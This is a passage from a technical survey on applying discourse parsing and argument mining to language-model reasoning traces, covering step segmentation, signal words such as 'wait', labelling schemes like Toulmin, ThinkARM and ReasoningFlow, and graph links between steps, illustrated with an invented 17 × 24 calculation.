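DeDisCo, a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on all the training data, won the task of naming relations. General-purpose models given only a prompt did much worse on the same task. In *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025), a collection of 52 datasets for testing language models' knowledge of discourse, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored between 36% and 57% depending on the framework, while DeDisCo scored between 65% and 83%. The gap was widest, at 45 points, for Segmented Discourse Representation Theory.

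Li and Carenini also tested whether prompted models could find the links in conversations. On chat from an online version of the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.660 for links alone and 0.388 when the relation also had to be right. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.775 and 0.607. Unlike in the student essays, choosing the relation was a large part of the difficulty, probably because there are more than a dozen relations and some are close in meaning.

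GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and the gap looks narrower with a newer model. Tomisaki and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Minecraft dialogues translated into Japanese. GPT-5.5 had an average F1 of 0.41 with instructions alone, 0.60 with one annotated dialogue as an example, and 0.72 with four. The fine-tuned model scored 0.79.

The biggest improvement was on narration, where GPT-5.5 went from 0.00 to 0.68. A model that strong can surely recognise that one event follows another, so the examples probably helped by showing when these annotators used the label. If so, some of the low scores for prompted models are due more to unfamiliar conventions than to poor understanding of the text.

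### Relations without a connective

People agree on connectives fairly easily. When Zeldes and colleagues had pairs of annotators mark them independently, the annotators' F1 against each other was between 0.92 and 0.95. But most relations don't have a connective; GUM contains about one for every four relations. Roughly another 40% of relations have some other signal, such as a pronoun, a question mark or an infinitive, and the researchers recorded no signal for 37%.

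The proportion of relations with a signal varies widely by type. Conditions almost always have one, usually "if". Only 42% of explanations, a class that includes evidence and justification, have one. This class is the closest to what argument mining calls support, so a program that relied on signal words would miss many of the reasons in a text. Signal words are also ambiguous. In GUM, "and" most often joins items in a list or sequence, but it also marks more than 200 causal relations.

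*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025), a set of tests in twelve languages, includes a direct test of unmarked relations. The model is given two neighbouring pieces of text and must supply the missing connective or state that none fits. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 12% without examples and 23% with them. Two people who each answered 30 English questions did better than every model, but they too found this the hardest of the eleven tasks. More than one connective is often reasonable, so scores are low partly because the test accepts only one answer.

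When Bu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name relations from the list of 17, it was right 48% of the time. Its most common mistake, made 222 times, was to label a cause as an explanation. It could often tell that "because" would fit, but not which of these two relations the word expressed. They use "cause" when one event brought about another, as in "Kim fell because Mary pushed her". An explanation gives grounds for believing something, as when a person predicts that a hat will fit because an identical one did before. The two versions of the bridge example differ in the same way, since the crack either caused the closure or is a reason to keep the bridge closed.

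Results for two of the languages in the competition suggest how much connectives help. DeDisCo labeled 97% of relations correctly in Thai but only 60% in Nigerian Pidgin, although it had roughly the same amount of training data for each. Li and Carenini attribute the difference to the many explicit connectives in the Thai collection. The languages and texts also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only indirect evidence.

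Tomisaki and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment by deleting words from the input. When they removed *demo*, the Japanese word for "but", the parser's F1 for contrast fell from 0.73 to 0.11, and it found only two of the 46 contrasts it had previously found in clauses with *demo*. Removing any of seven other common expressions, including words for "so" and "then", barely changed the F1 for the relations they were supposed to signal.

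### Unfamiliar genres

A parser also loses accuracy on types of text that it has not seen in training. To measure this, the organisers of the competition included GENTLE, a collection that no system could train on. It follows the same annotation rules as GUM but contains eight less common genres, among them poetry, legal documents, live commentary on video games, and mathematical proofs.

*DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (2025) lists both collections, GUM and GENTLE, twice, once with relations from the enhanced tree and once with Penn-style relations. DeDisCo's accuracy fell from 76.5% on GUM to 68.3% on GENTLE for the tree relations, and from 73.5% to 67.3% for the Penn ones. The weaker third-placed system fell further on the tree relations, from 64.2% to 53.5%.

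The drop was larger between newspaper articles and talks. DeDisCo labeled 83.5% of relations correctly in the *Wall Street Journal* but 69.0% in English TED talks, which were also unavailable for training.

Dividing the text into units was less of a problem. With sentence boundaries supplied, the best system did as well on GENTLE (0.941) as on GUM (0.937). Without them, the same team's system scored lower on GENTLE (0.877) than on GUM (0.913), probably because it is harder to tell where sentences end in the unusual genres.

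These losses may be partly because parsers learn patterns specific to a genre. Tomisaki and colleagues tested this by hiding different parts of the input from their Japanese parser. When they replaced the words of every earlier clause with a placeholder, the average F1 fell only from 0.81 to 0.75. When they restored the words and removed the earlier relations instead, the average F1 fell to 0.47.

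So the parser made many of its decisions from the pattern of previous labels and relied little on what the players had said. This works in the Minecraft dialogues because the players follow a routine: one gives an instruction, the other places some blocks, and the first approves or corrects the result. Reasoning traces have routines too, but a parser trained on newspapers or game chat would not have learned them.

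## Dividing a trace into steps and reading its signal words

The eight steps of the invented trace were numbered, but a real trace is continuous text, so a parser has to decide where each step begins and ends before it can label or link any of them. *TRACES* (2026), which proposes a way to stop a model's reasoning early and save computation, finds no consensus on what a step is and lists sentence breaks, paragraph breaks, special markers and prompted models among the methods used to divide traces.

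### What each size of unit hides

Suppose the model wrote the invented trace as three paragraphs: steps 1 to 4, steps 5 and 6, and steps 7 and 8. The task is then considerably smaller if the units are paragraphs rather than steps.

| Unit | Number of units | Pairs that might be linked |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 3 | 3 |
| Sentence | 8 | 28 |
| Clause | 11 | 55 |

Paragraphs take little work to annotate, but the first one contains both a correct product (340) and a wrong one (78), so it can't be labeled simply "correct" or "incorrect". The second paragraph corrects one of these numbers and reuses the other. If each paragraph were a single unit, the correction and the reuse would both link the same two units, and the graph wouldn't show which number was corrected.

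Dividing the trace into sentences solves that problem but leaves another. Step 7, "Let me check another way: 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, which makes 408," is one sentence that contains a plan, two products and a sum. With one label per sentence, an annotator can label it a check or a calculation, but not both. If one of the products were wrong, the annotator could mark only the whole sentence as wrong, not the product.

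Splitting by clause separates all four parts but creates nearly twice as many possible links. Some clauses also mean little by themselves, such as "which makes 408".

Lee and colleagues compromise in *ReasoningFlow* by using the sentence as the default unit but splitting it if its clauses do different jobs. For example, they split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a result and a plan. Under this rule, step 7 would presumably become two units, the plan and the calculations.

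*StepWiser* (2025), which trains models to judge reasoning step by step, defines a unit by its purpose instead. Text that serves one objective stays together, and a new unit begins when the objective changes, for instance when the model moves from solving to verifying. Step 7 would probably remain whole, because all of it serves the check. This rule suits a judge that needs enough text to evaluate, while the previous one suits a parser that has to trace a single number.

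Paragraphs seem adequate units for counting how often models do something. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted the paragraphs of traces into seventeen kinds of mental process, and 82.2% of the paragraphs received exactly one label. When they divided 100 of the traces into sentences instead, they had 1.63 times as many units but found broadly the same patterns. Paragraphs are less suitable for marking links between units, because when a paragraph does two things, a link to it doesn't show which one is meant.

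### Blank lines, formulas and code

Most researchers start a new step at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which has several models evaluate the same trace. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this practice by arguing that models tend to write their reasoning in paragraphs and that the steps in PRM800K, a large human-annotated collection, also follow line breaks. It acknowledges that researchers have done little to validate the practice directly.

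Formulas are an obvious difficulty. A model might write a single sentence like this:

```
The total is

17 × 20 + 17 × 4

= 340 + 68

= 408.
```

The blank-line rule would divide it into four steps, none of them a complete sentence. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) points out that a rule based on line breaks will also merge distinct steps if the model writes them on one line.

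*Reasoning Jury* splits at a blank line only if a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before it, and reports that this is more robust for code and long algebraic derivations. Lee and colleagues use a similar rule but also require the next paragraph to begin with a capital letter. Both rules would keep the example above in one piece. However, they would also leave a whole computer program undivided if none of its lines ended in a full stop, and would merge two separate calculations if the model left out the punctuation. They are therefore safer as a first pass than as the final division.

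### How *ReasoningFlow* divides a trace

Lee and colleagues use their rule as a first pass. They had originally asked a language model to divide the entire trace, but the pieces often didn't match the original text exactly, and some were more than 10,000 characters long. The final procedure has three stages:

1. A rule divides the trace into paragraphs, as described above.
2. A language model divides each paragraph into steps, following definitions and examples.
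3. A program matches any altered steps to the original text.

The third stage is necessary because a language model writes out the steps again and may change a space or a mathematical symbol. The program looks for the alignment with the greatest total length of common subsequences, which are characters that occur in both versions in the same order. If the model writes "17 x 20 = 340" with a letter x where the original has a multiplication sign, the two versions still share twelve of their thirteen characters, so the program can easily find the right place.

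Lee and colleagues compared the program's steps with those a person had marked. Of the mismatches, 95.6% were one-to-many, meaning that either the program or the person divided a sentence the other left whole. The program divided too much in 64.2% of these cases and too little in 35.8%. These percentages don't show how often mismatches occurred. The share of one-to-many mismatches is high partly because no step was allowed to be longer than a sentence.

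This kind of error is fairly harmless if the pieces stay in order and keep their links. Merging two pieces restores the human-marked step, and Lee and colleagues judged from examples that the overall shape of the graph survived. They didn't measure the effect on scores, and their tests of labelling and linking used human-marked steps. Under scoring as strict as that used for the GPT pipeline on student essays, even harmless differences in boundaries would produce very low scores.

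Other researchers prevent alterations to the text instead of repairing them. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces* cuts the trace into fragments at punctuation and line breaks and has the model decide only whether a new step begins at each gap, so the model never rewrites the trace. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) prompts the model to produce pieces that reproduce the trace exactly when joined in order. A program can check for an exact match but not whether the boundaries are sensible, and *Reasoning Jury* warns that a model may place them differently each time it divides the same trace.

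### Cutting at signal words

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a program rather than a language model to divide traces into steps. The program begins a new step at words and phrases such as "so", "wait", "however" and "let me verify", and merges any step shorter than 100 characters with the next one.

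On 545 traces from a small DeepSeek model answering graduate-level science questions, 91.5% of the program's steps matched GPT-5 Mini's. Nearly all the rest were too long. The figure probably overstates the program's accuracy, because the reference steps came from a language model rather than a person, and GPT-5 Mini had also helped choose the signal words.

The first five steps of the invented trace total only 85 characters, so the program would merge them with step 6. The error and its correction would then be in the same unit, so no link could represent the conflict between them. Real steps are usually longer, but short corrections are common enough for this to matter.

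Banfi and colleagues also tried grouping sentences by meaning, using text embeddings. The groups often reflected sentence length and recurring signal words more than the reasoning. The researchers consider their word list specific to each model and did not test it on code, where such words may be scarce.

### Counting "wait"

Signal words are attractive because they work well in human text. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a study of what language models infer from connectives, notes that words like "because" and "however" often mark a relation unambiguously. Many researchers studying traces have gone further and treated a word as evidence of a behaviour.

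*ReflCtrl* (2025) divides a trace at blank lines and classifies a step as self-reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". *From Emergence to Control* (2025) uses a list of seventeen expressions, including "reconsider" and "try again", but on DeepSeek-R1 outputs "wait" alone accounted for about 97.2% of the detections.

*SRPO* counts a whole response as an "aha response" if it contains any word on its list, which includes "but" and "maybe". A longer response is more likely to contain one of them by chance. If each 100 words of text had a 5% chance of containing a listed word, a 200-word response would qualify about 10% of the time and a 2,000-word response about 64% of the time. Responses tend to lengthen during training, so this count could rise even if the model used the listed words at the same rate. Measuring how many listed words appear per thousand words of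 text avoids this problem.

Counting also misses reflection that uses none of the listed words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* therefore added a language model to look for implicit cases and remove false positives, but this model also made mistakes, especially on long responses. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which GPT-4o labels a shift only if there is both an explicit sign of reconsideration and a material change of strategy. The paper cites earlier findings that keyword detectors often mistake hedging or wordiness for insight.

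The lists transfer only partly between models. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found largely the same reflection words in models from three other families, including one for finance. They all use "wait", but a model can learn to use other signal words, as one of the exceptions below shows.

### "Wait" and wrong answers

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured signal words more carefully than a count allows. At each paragraph break in a trace, they recorded how probable the model considered each possible next word. They averaged these probabilities over the breaks in a trace, and then separately over traces with right and wrong final answers. The problems came from two mathematics tests and a science test. These are the results for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output:

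| Word opening a paragraph | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15.4% | 25.8% |
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| But | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% |

QwQ-32B showed a similar gap for "alternatively", 7.8% compared with 17.8%. But "the" was associated with right answers in one model and wrong answers in the other, so some associations are probably specific to one model. The lists of associated words changed little across three sizes of the DeepSeek-trained model and varied more between training methods.

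Hard problems probably produce both more hesitation and more wrong answers, so the averages, which combine easy and hard problems, don't show that "wait" leads to errors. When Hwang and colleagues prevented models from using the words associated with wrong answers, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the DeepSeek-trained model and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. The banned words included ordinary ones like "if" and "in", so the experiment can't isolate the effect of "wait", but it doesn't support the idea that such words are only harmful.

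To study each "wait", the researchers then cut traces off at successive points, asked the model for an answer, and measured the probability of the correct one. This probability often jumped suddenly. They called a "wait" before the largest jump "rethink" and one after it "recall". A "rethink" often introduced a new idea, while a "recall" often introduced a check of an answer the model had effectively reached.

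A model trained on only about 1,000 traces used roughly 1.5 times as many rethink "waits" as the DeepSeek-trained model. But a rethink "wait" in the DeepSeek-trained model was about four times as likely to precede a very large increase in the probability of the right answer. The model trained on fewer traces seems to have learned to use the word better than it learned when to use it. This interpretation is tentative because the two categories depend only on position, and a "wait" before the increase may not have contributed to it.

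### Where the word comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether "wait" is a natural product of learning to reason. If it is, the word should appear whenever reinforcement learning makes a model much better at mathematics. They followed the word through the training histories of openly available models, sampling solutions to problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics questions. They counted a model as writing "wait" if the word appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

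| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone, starting without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, starting without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The eighteen models in the first row improved by a median of 42.9 percentage points. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace "wait". The exception in the second row, a model from Nvidia, tends to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

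OLMo-3's intermediate versions are public, so researchers can trace when the model began using the word. It appeared only 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining, and 4.03 times after a later training stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model then raised the rate from about 5 to about 12.7.

Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 traces full of "Wait", after which it used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. When they then applied their own version of reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens.

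These results suggest that "wait" is largely a stylistic habit that models learn from their training data. They also fit the earlier finding that DeepSeek's base model already used the word. The evidence is limited to English mathematics and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so reinforcement learning on a much larger scale could have different effects. A model that never writes "wait" may also still correct itself without marking the correction in the text.

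### What a parser can do with the word

A word that a model uses out of habit can still carry information. Kou and colleagues had the final OLMo-3 model continue pairs of unfinished solutions, one correct and one with an added arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in its next two sentences. The word appeared after 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without. For the base model, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%.

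They summarised the difference with a measure from signal detection theory,

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve and 0 means no ability to tell errors from correct steps. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word had become a better sign of an error. It had also become more frequent after correct work. If one step in ten were wrong, "wait" would follow about 74 of the 100 errors in 1,000 steps, but also about 229 of the 900 correct steps. Only a quarter of its uses would then follow an error.

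The same word can also do quite different things in a trace. Here are three possible continuations of the invented one:

- "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68" contradicts an earlier step.
- "Wait, splitting 17 would be easier" changes the plan without contradicting anything.
- "Wait, so the total is 408" just repeats a result.

A parser that always treated "wait" as a correction would be wrong about the last two. In their guidelines, Lee and colleagues tell annotators not to classify a step as a reflection only because it has the form "Wait" followed by a fact. Their scheme also contains relations that no connective expresses reliably, such as the link between a result and the plan it motivates.

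Even finding the word "wait" takes some care, because its punctuation can change during training. In OLMo-3, the share written as "Wait," with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5% during reinforcement learning, so a program that searched for the comma would have missed most of the later cases. The word's frequency also depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At a lower temperature, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens. A frequency threshold that works for one model or setting may therefore fail for another.

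Human checks are still needed when a language model replaces the word list. Kou and colleagues used language models as judges. In a sample of 60 sentences, one judge's labels showed genuine revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during OLMo-3's training, while human annotators' labels showed a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. A second judge's results were much closer to the human ones.

A sensible parser would treat "wait" as a reason to look for a correction, but would mark one only if the new step contradicts an earlier one. Researchers could test this by deleting the signal words from the parser's input, as Tomisaki and colleagues did with the Japanese word for "but". Some loss of accuracy would be legitimate, because Liu, Wan and Strube (2024) showed in *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?* that removing a connective sometimes changes the relation itself.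 Without "alternatively", for instance, a second method can look like the next stage of the first. But the parser should still find the correction in step 5 of the invented trace, since 17 × 4 can't be both 78 and 68.

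## Labelling what each step does

Once a parser has divided a trace into steps, it has to label what each one does. Researchers have taken labels from theories of argument and studies of how people solve problems, and some have designed new ones for traces.

### Toulmin's parts of an argument

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed that an argument has up to six parts. The table follows the summary of these parts in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making AI agents' decisions auditable, and applies them to the bridge example and step 6 of the invented trace.

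| Part | Role | The bridge | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What someone asserts | The bridge should stay closed | The total is 408 |
| Data | Facts offered in support | Inspectors found a crack | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 |
| Warrant | Rule that leads from data to claim | A cracked bridge may be unsafe | To multiply by 24, multiply by 20 and by 4 and add |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | Records of past collapses | A proof of that rule |
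| Qualifier | Strength of the claim | Presumably | None |
| Rebuttal | Condition under which the claim fails | The crack is only in the paint | One of the products is wrong |

The trace states the claim and the data but leaves out the warrant and the backing, which most readers could supply. The rebuttal has a rough counterpart, since the earlier total of 418 was wrong because of an error in one of the products. But step 5 corrects that product after the fact, while Toulmin's rebuttal is a condition that an arguer can state in advance.

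Toulmin's parts also leave no obvious place for comments such as "Wait" or "That looks right". Kim and Yang's *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to the other paper with that title, therefore adds two labels based on the psychologist John Flavell's work on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Monitoring covers self-checking and tracking progress, and evaluation covers judgments about whether the reasoning is correct.

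Kim and Yang trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to apply the eight labels, using about 100,000 sentences that GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had labelled. It reads one sentence at a time, estimates the probability of each label, and keeps every label above 0.5, so a sentence can have several labels or none. In their examples, "The answer is (B), which is correct" is both a claim and an evaluation, while "Hmm" has no label. Kim and Yang use the output to score whole traces, and they also tried the score as a training reward.

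To test the classifier, three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.672, and the classifier's macro F1 against their labels was 0.666. Kim and Yang see these similar numbers as a sign that the classifier is near the human limit and that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguity in the task. But kappa and F1 aren't directly comparable. To support their claim, Kim and Yang would need to report the annotators' F1 against one another, as Stab and Gurevych did for essays.

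The classifier did best on qualifiers (0.821), which usually contain a visible phrase such as "I think", and worst on warrants (0.547). Kim and Yang explain that warrants are often implicit and overlap with neighbouring categories. In one of their own examples, they label a sentence as backing because it applies a theorem called the tower law. But the theorem allows the next step, so it is the warrant by Toulmin's definition. The backing would be a proof of the theorem.

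### Episodes of problem solving

A student's thinking aloud resembles a reasoning trace more closely than an essay does because it includes false starts and checks. Mathematics education researcher Alan Schoenfeld based a theory on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. His theory, published in 1985, divides a session into episodes according to what the student is doing.

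Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, turned the episodes into labels for single sentences. Their framework, ThinkARM, has eight:

- **Read:** restate the problem.
- **Analyse:** recall theory or draw an inference, without calculating.
- **Plan:** announce the next step.
- **Implement:** calculate or otherwise carry out the plan.
- **Explore:** suggest a tentative idea.
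- **Verify:** judge whether a result or method is right.
- **Monitor:** pause or comment briefly, as in "Let me think".
- **Answer:** give an answer to the problem, even a provisional one.

The first six are Schoenfeld's original episodes. "Monitor" was added to the theory later, and Li and colleagues added "answer" because models are trained to finish with an answer.

An episode can last for many sentences, and a sentence inside it may do something different from the episode as a whole. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, the first attempt to apply Schoenfeld's theory to traces. In one version, which they call "Plan during Verify", the model is checking an answer but the current sentence only plans the check. They therefore labelled each paragraph as general, explore or verify, and then labelled the sentences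 within it separately.

ThinkARM drops the paragraph labels to make large comparisons simpler. But if step 7 of the invented trace were several sentences, "24 × 10 = 240" would probably be labelled implementation, and nothing in its label would connect it to a check. According to Lee and colleagues, *Thought Anchors*, another labelling scheme, by contrast labels every sentence in a check of the whole solution "self-checking", so the labels don't show which sentences contain a calculation that could be wrong.

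### What ThinkARM found

Li and colleagues applied ThinkARM to 410,991 sentences that fifteen models wrote while solving 100 olympiad-level problems. People labelled 7,067 of the sentences. GPT-5 agreed with them on 86.3% (kappa 0.83), so the researchers used it to label the full set.

GPT-5's most common mistake was to label analysis as implementation, which it did with 16% of the sentences that people had labelled analysis. The guidebook may be partly responsible, because it classes sentences like "Let's denote..." as analysis but also lists "Let's denote x=10" as a sign of implementation. Step 4, "So the total is 418", is also ambiguous, because it is both a conclusion that follows a calculation, which the guidebook counts as implementation, and a provisional answer to the problem, which it counts as an answer. This ambiguity seems to have caused little trouble, since GPT-5 gave the same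 label to 97% of the sentences that people had labelled as answers.

The clearest comparison in the results is between two modes of the same model, Qwen-3-32B. With reasoning switched off, 65.8% of its text was implementation, and exploring and verifying together made up only 4.4%. With reasoning switched on, implementation fell to 36.9% of the text, while exploring and verifying rose to 22.1%. Because the responses were nearly five times as long, implementation still grew from about 1,700 tokens per problem to 4,800, but exploring and verifying grew far more.

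Reasoning models also tended to follow the same order, with reading, analysis and planning most common near the start of a trace, implementation in the middle, and verification towards the end. Exploration often alternated with monitoring or verification, a pattern much rarer in ordinary models.

In a sample of 500 traces, a larger share of exploration was correlated with wrong answers, while moving from exploration to monitoring or analysis was correlated with right ones. As with "wait", problem difficulty could explain the link between exploration and wrong answers.

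Li and colleagues also used the labels to see what is lost when a model is trained to write shorter traces. They compared three such training methods on a small DeepSeek model. One of them, L1, reduced the average response from 9,897 tokens to 2,437. It removed a disproportionate amount of verification, which fell from 11.4% of the text to 7.0%, and token counts alone would not have revealed this. A method by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette shortened responses less, to 5,312 tokens, and kept verification at 9.9%.

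### Another way to draw the lines

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) takes its labels from a general educational classification of thinking rather than from research on problem solving. The categories are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Repeating the question word for word is labelled remembering and paraphrasing it is labelled understanding, whereas Schoenfeld's theory treats both as reading. Recalling a theorem is also labelled remembering, but Schoenfeld's theory treats it as analysis.

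Two people applied Bloom's labels to 1,633 steps with a kappa of 0.89, so the categories are clear enough to use consistently. But high agreement doesn't show which scheme is better, because two reliable schemes can group the same sentences differently. The choice depends on what the labels are for. For example, a program looking for errors needs to distinguish a recalled theorem, which may be wrong, from a repetition of the question.

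### Labels made for traces

*ReasoningFlow* has labels that Lee and colleagues chose partly with error detection in mind. There are three main ones. Reasoning derives something new from earlier steps, planning introduces what comes next, and reflection gives an opinion on earlier steps, as in "This is confusing". The other five are special cases of reasoning:

- **Fact:** knowledge from outside the question and the earlier steps.
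- **Restatement:** a repetition of the question or an earlier step.
- **Assumption:** a premise marked as possibly untrue.
- **Example:** an instance of a general idea.
- **Conclusion:** an answer to the question, including one that the model later rejects.

Several of these labels depend on more than the form of the sentence. The guidelines give "2^10 is 1024" as an example of a fact. "17 × 20 = 340" looks much the same, but it should count as reasoning because it uses a number from the question. The guidelines also include a test for reflection. If the label is right, removing the step should leave the reasoning logically complete.

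Assumptions and examples are rare, at 2.8% and 1.1% of steps, but assumptions in particular need their own label. A proof by contradiction starts from a statement that the writer intends to disprove. Without the label, a program could flag that statement, and everything derived from it, as errors.

The next table applies the published definitions of all three schemes to the invented trace, assuming the user asked "What is 17 × 24?" Some of the labels are debatable.

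| Step | Toulmin and Flavell | ThinkARM | *ReasoningFlow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We need 17 × 24. | Data | Read | Restatement |
| 2. 17 × 20 = 340. | Data | Implement | Reasoning |
| 3. 17 × 4 = 78. | Data | Implement | Reasoning |
| 4. So the total is 418. | Claim | Answer | Conclusion |
| 5. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68. | Monitoring, data | Verify | Reasoning |
| 6. So the total is 408. | Claim | Answer | Conclusion |
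| 7. Let me check another way... | Monitoring, data, claim | Verify | Planning, then reasoning |
| 8. The answer is 408. | Claim | Answer | Conclusion |

Steps 2 and 3 have the same label in every column, although one is right and the other wrong, because the labels describe what a step does, not whether it succeeds. No label shows that step 5 contradicts step 3 either.

### A claim and a premise at once

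Step 2 is labelled as data in the first column of the table, but it could just as well be a claim. When the model writes "17 × 20 = 340", it makes an assertion that a reader could dispute. The same equation is then data for the total of 408 in step 6. The label therefore depends on how a step relates to other steps. Step 6 is likewise a claim in relation to steps 2 and 5 and data in relation to step 8.

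When reasoning forms a chain, every step between the first and the last is both a claim and a premise. If each of 100 steps supports the next, 98 of them have both roles.

Theorists of argument met the same problem in human writing. Stab and Gurevych describe three solutions:

- Monroe Beardsley gave a unit in the middle of a chain both labels.
- Trudy Govier used a different label for each level, such as "main claim" and "subclaim".
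- Robin Cohen called only the unit at the top a claim and everything below it a premise.

None of these works well for a long trace. Beardsley's solution would give most steps the same two labels, which would give little information about any of them. Cohen's would leave a single claim above hundreds of premises. Levels become ambiguous when a trace reuses a result, because 340 might be one link from the answer by one route and five by another.

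Stab and Gurevych's essay scheme combines the second and third solutions, and its links show when one premise supports another. The labels remain informative because essays are short. In a trace, the links have to provide nearly all the information about each step's role. "Premise" is best understood as a relation between two steps, as in "step 2 is a premise for step 6."

Kim and Yang's classifier can label a sentence as both claim and data, but it can't determine what the sentence is data for. It classifies each sentence alone, so it has no information about how a later step uses the result. It probably relies a good deal on wording, for example by treating "So" as a sign of a claim.

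*ReasoningFlow* mostly avoids the difficulty because its labels depend on the step and what came before it. For example, it labels "17 × 20 = 340" as reasoning whether or not later steps use it.

### Why a plan is neither

Claims and premises are statements that can be true or false. "Let me check another way" in step 7 is not a claim or a premise, because it can't be either true or false. The check it announces may be pointless, but that wouldn't make the sentence false. Removing the sentence would leave the evidence for the total of 408 just as strong.

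Essay writers also plan, but usually before writing the final version. Argument-mining schemes can therefore do without a label for plans and treat the few sentences that announce what an essay will do as outside the argument. Doing the same with a trace would leave many steps unlabelled and unconnected to the rest. For example, the plan in step 7 explains why the model starts multiplying 24 by 10 after it already has a total.

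Some plans do come with an argument. "Splitting 17 would be easier" is a claim about which method to use, and a model might give reasons for it. Argument mining can represent this in the same way as the claim that the library should open on Sundays. But the reasons support only the choice of method, so a parser would be wrong to treat them as premises for the answer, 408.

The distinction matters for finding errors. Lee and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to judge individual steps, and found that 24% to 51% of the steps these models flagged as errors in *ReasoningFlow* traces were planning or reflection. They argue that, by definition, neither type can be erroneous. That is convincing for plans but less so for reflections. If "That looks right" followed step 4, it would be a false statement about the total of 418, which a monitor might well be right to flag.

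### Which human labels carry over

Lee and colleagues suggest that the parts of a trace roughly correspond to those in the essay scheme. A conclusion resembles a major claim, reasoning resembles the lesser claims, and a fact resembles the underlying evidence.

The major claim is the easiest label to carry over from essays to traces, because the question determines what counts as an answer. But while an essay normally restates a single position, a trace can assert several incompatible answers. A parser must not merge answers such as 418 and 408 as two versions of one claim.

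The label "data" can be kept for a narrower category: facts and information in the question that the trace uses without deriving them. For steps between these and the final answer, "claim" and "premise" are more useful as names for the two ends of a link than as step labels. A rebuttal can also be treated as a link, from the correction to the step it contradicts. Qualifiers are easy to detect and could be marked on any step in addition to its label, since "maybe the total is 408" is still an answer. Warrants are the least promising labels because traces so often omit them.

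Schoenfeld's "plan" and "read" become planning and restatement with almost no change. "Verify" has to be split among three labels. Announcing a check is planning, doing the calculation is reasoning, and giving a verdict such as "That looks right" is reflection. Their connection to an earlier result makes them parts of a check. Analysis and implementation merge into reasoning, which removes the boundary that GPT-5 had the most difficulty with, but the boundary between reasoning and planning remains difficult. Lee and colleagues' annotators disagreed about how to label a sentence stating that the midpoint formula could be used to find a point's coordinates, which both draws an inference and announces the next calculation.

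## Linking the steps: relations and the shape of the graph

Correct and incorrect products get the same label in the previous section, but links can distinguish them because they show which results the model later used and which it replaced. In the invented trace, steps 2 and 3 lead to step 4, the wrong total. Step 5 attacks step 3. Steps 2 and 5 lead to step 6, the right total, and step 7 supports step 6 by reaching 408 a different way.

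### Why these links don't fit in a tree

The link from step 2 to step 4 crosses the link from step 3 to step 5, so a projective tree would have to omit either a premise of the wrong total or the correction.

An argument tree like those in the essay scheme would allow step 2 only one target. If the annotator chose step 4, the right total would seem to rest on step 5 alone, but 408 does not follow from 68 alone. If the annotator chose step 6, the wrong total would lack the link from step 2 instead.

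In a directed acyclic graph, arrows may cross, and a unit may have several arrows in and out. The only rule is that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

### Entailment trees and premise links

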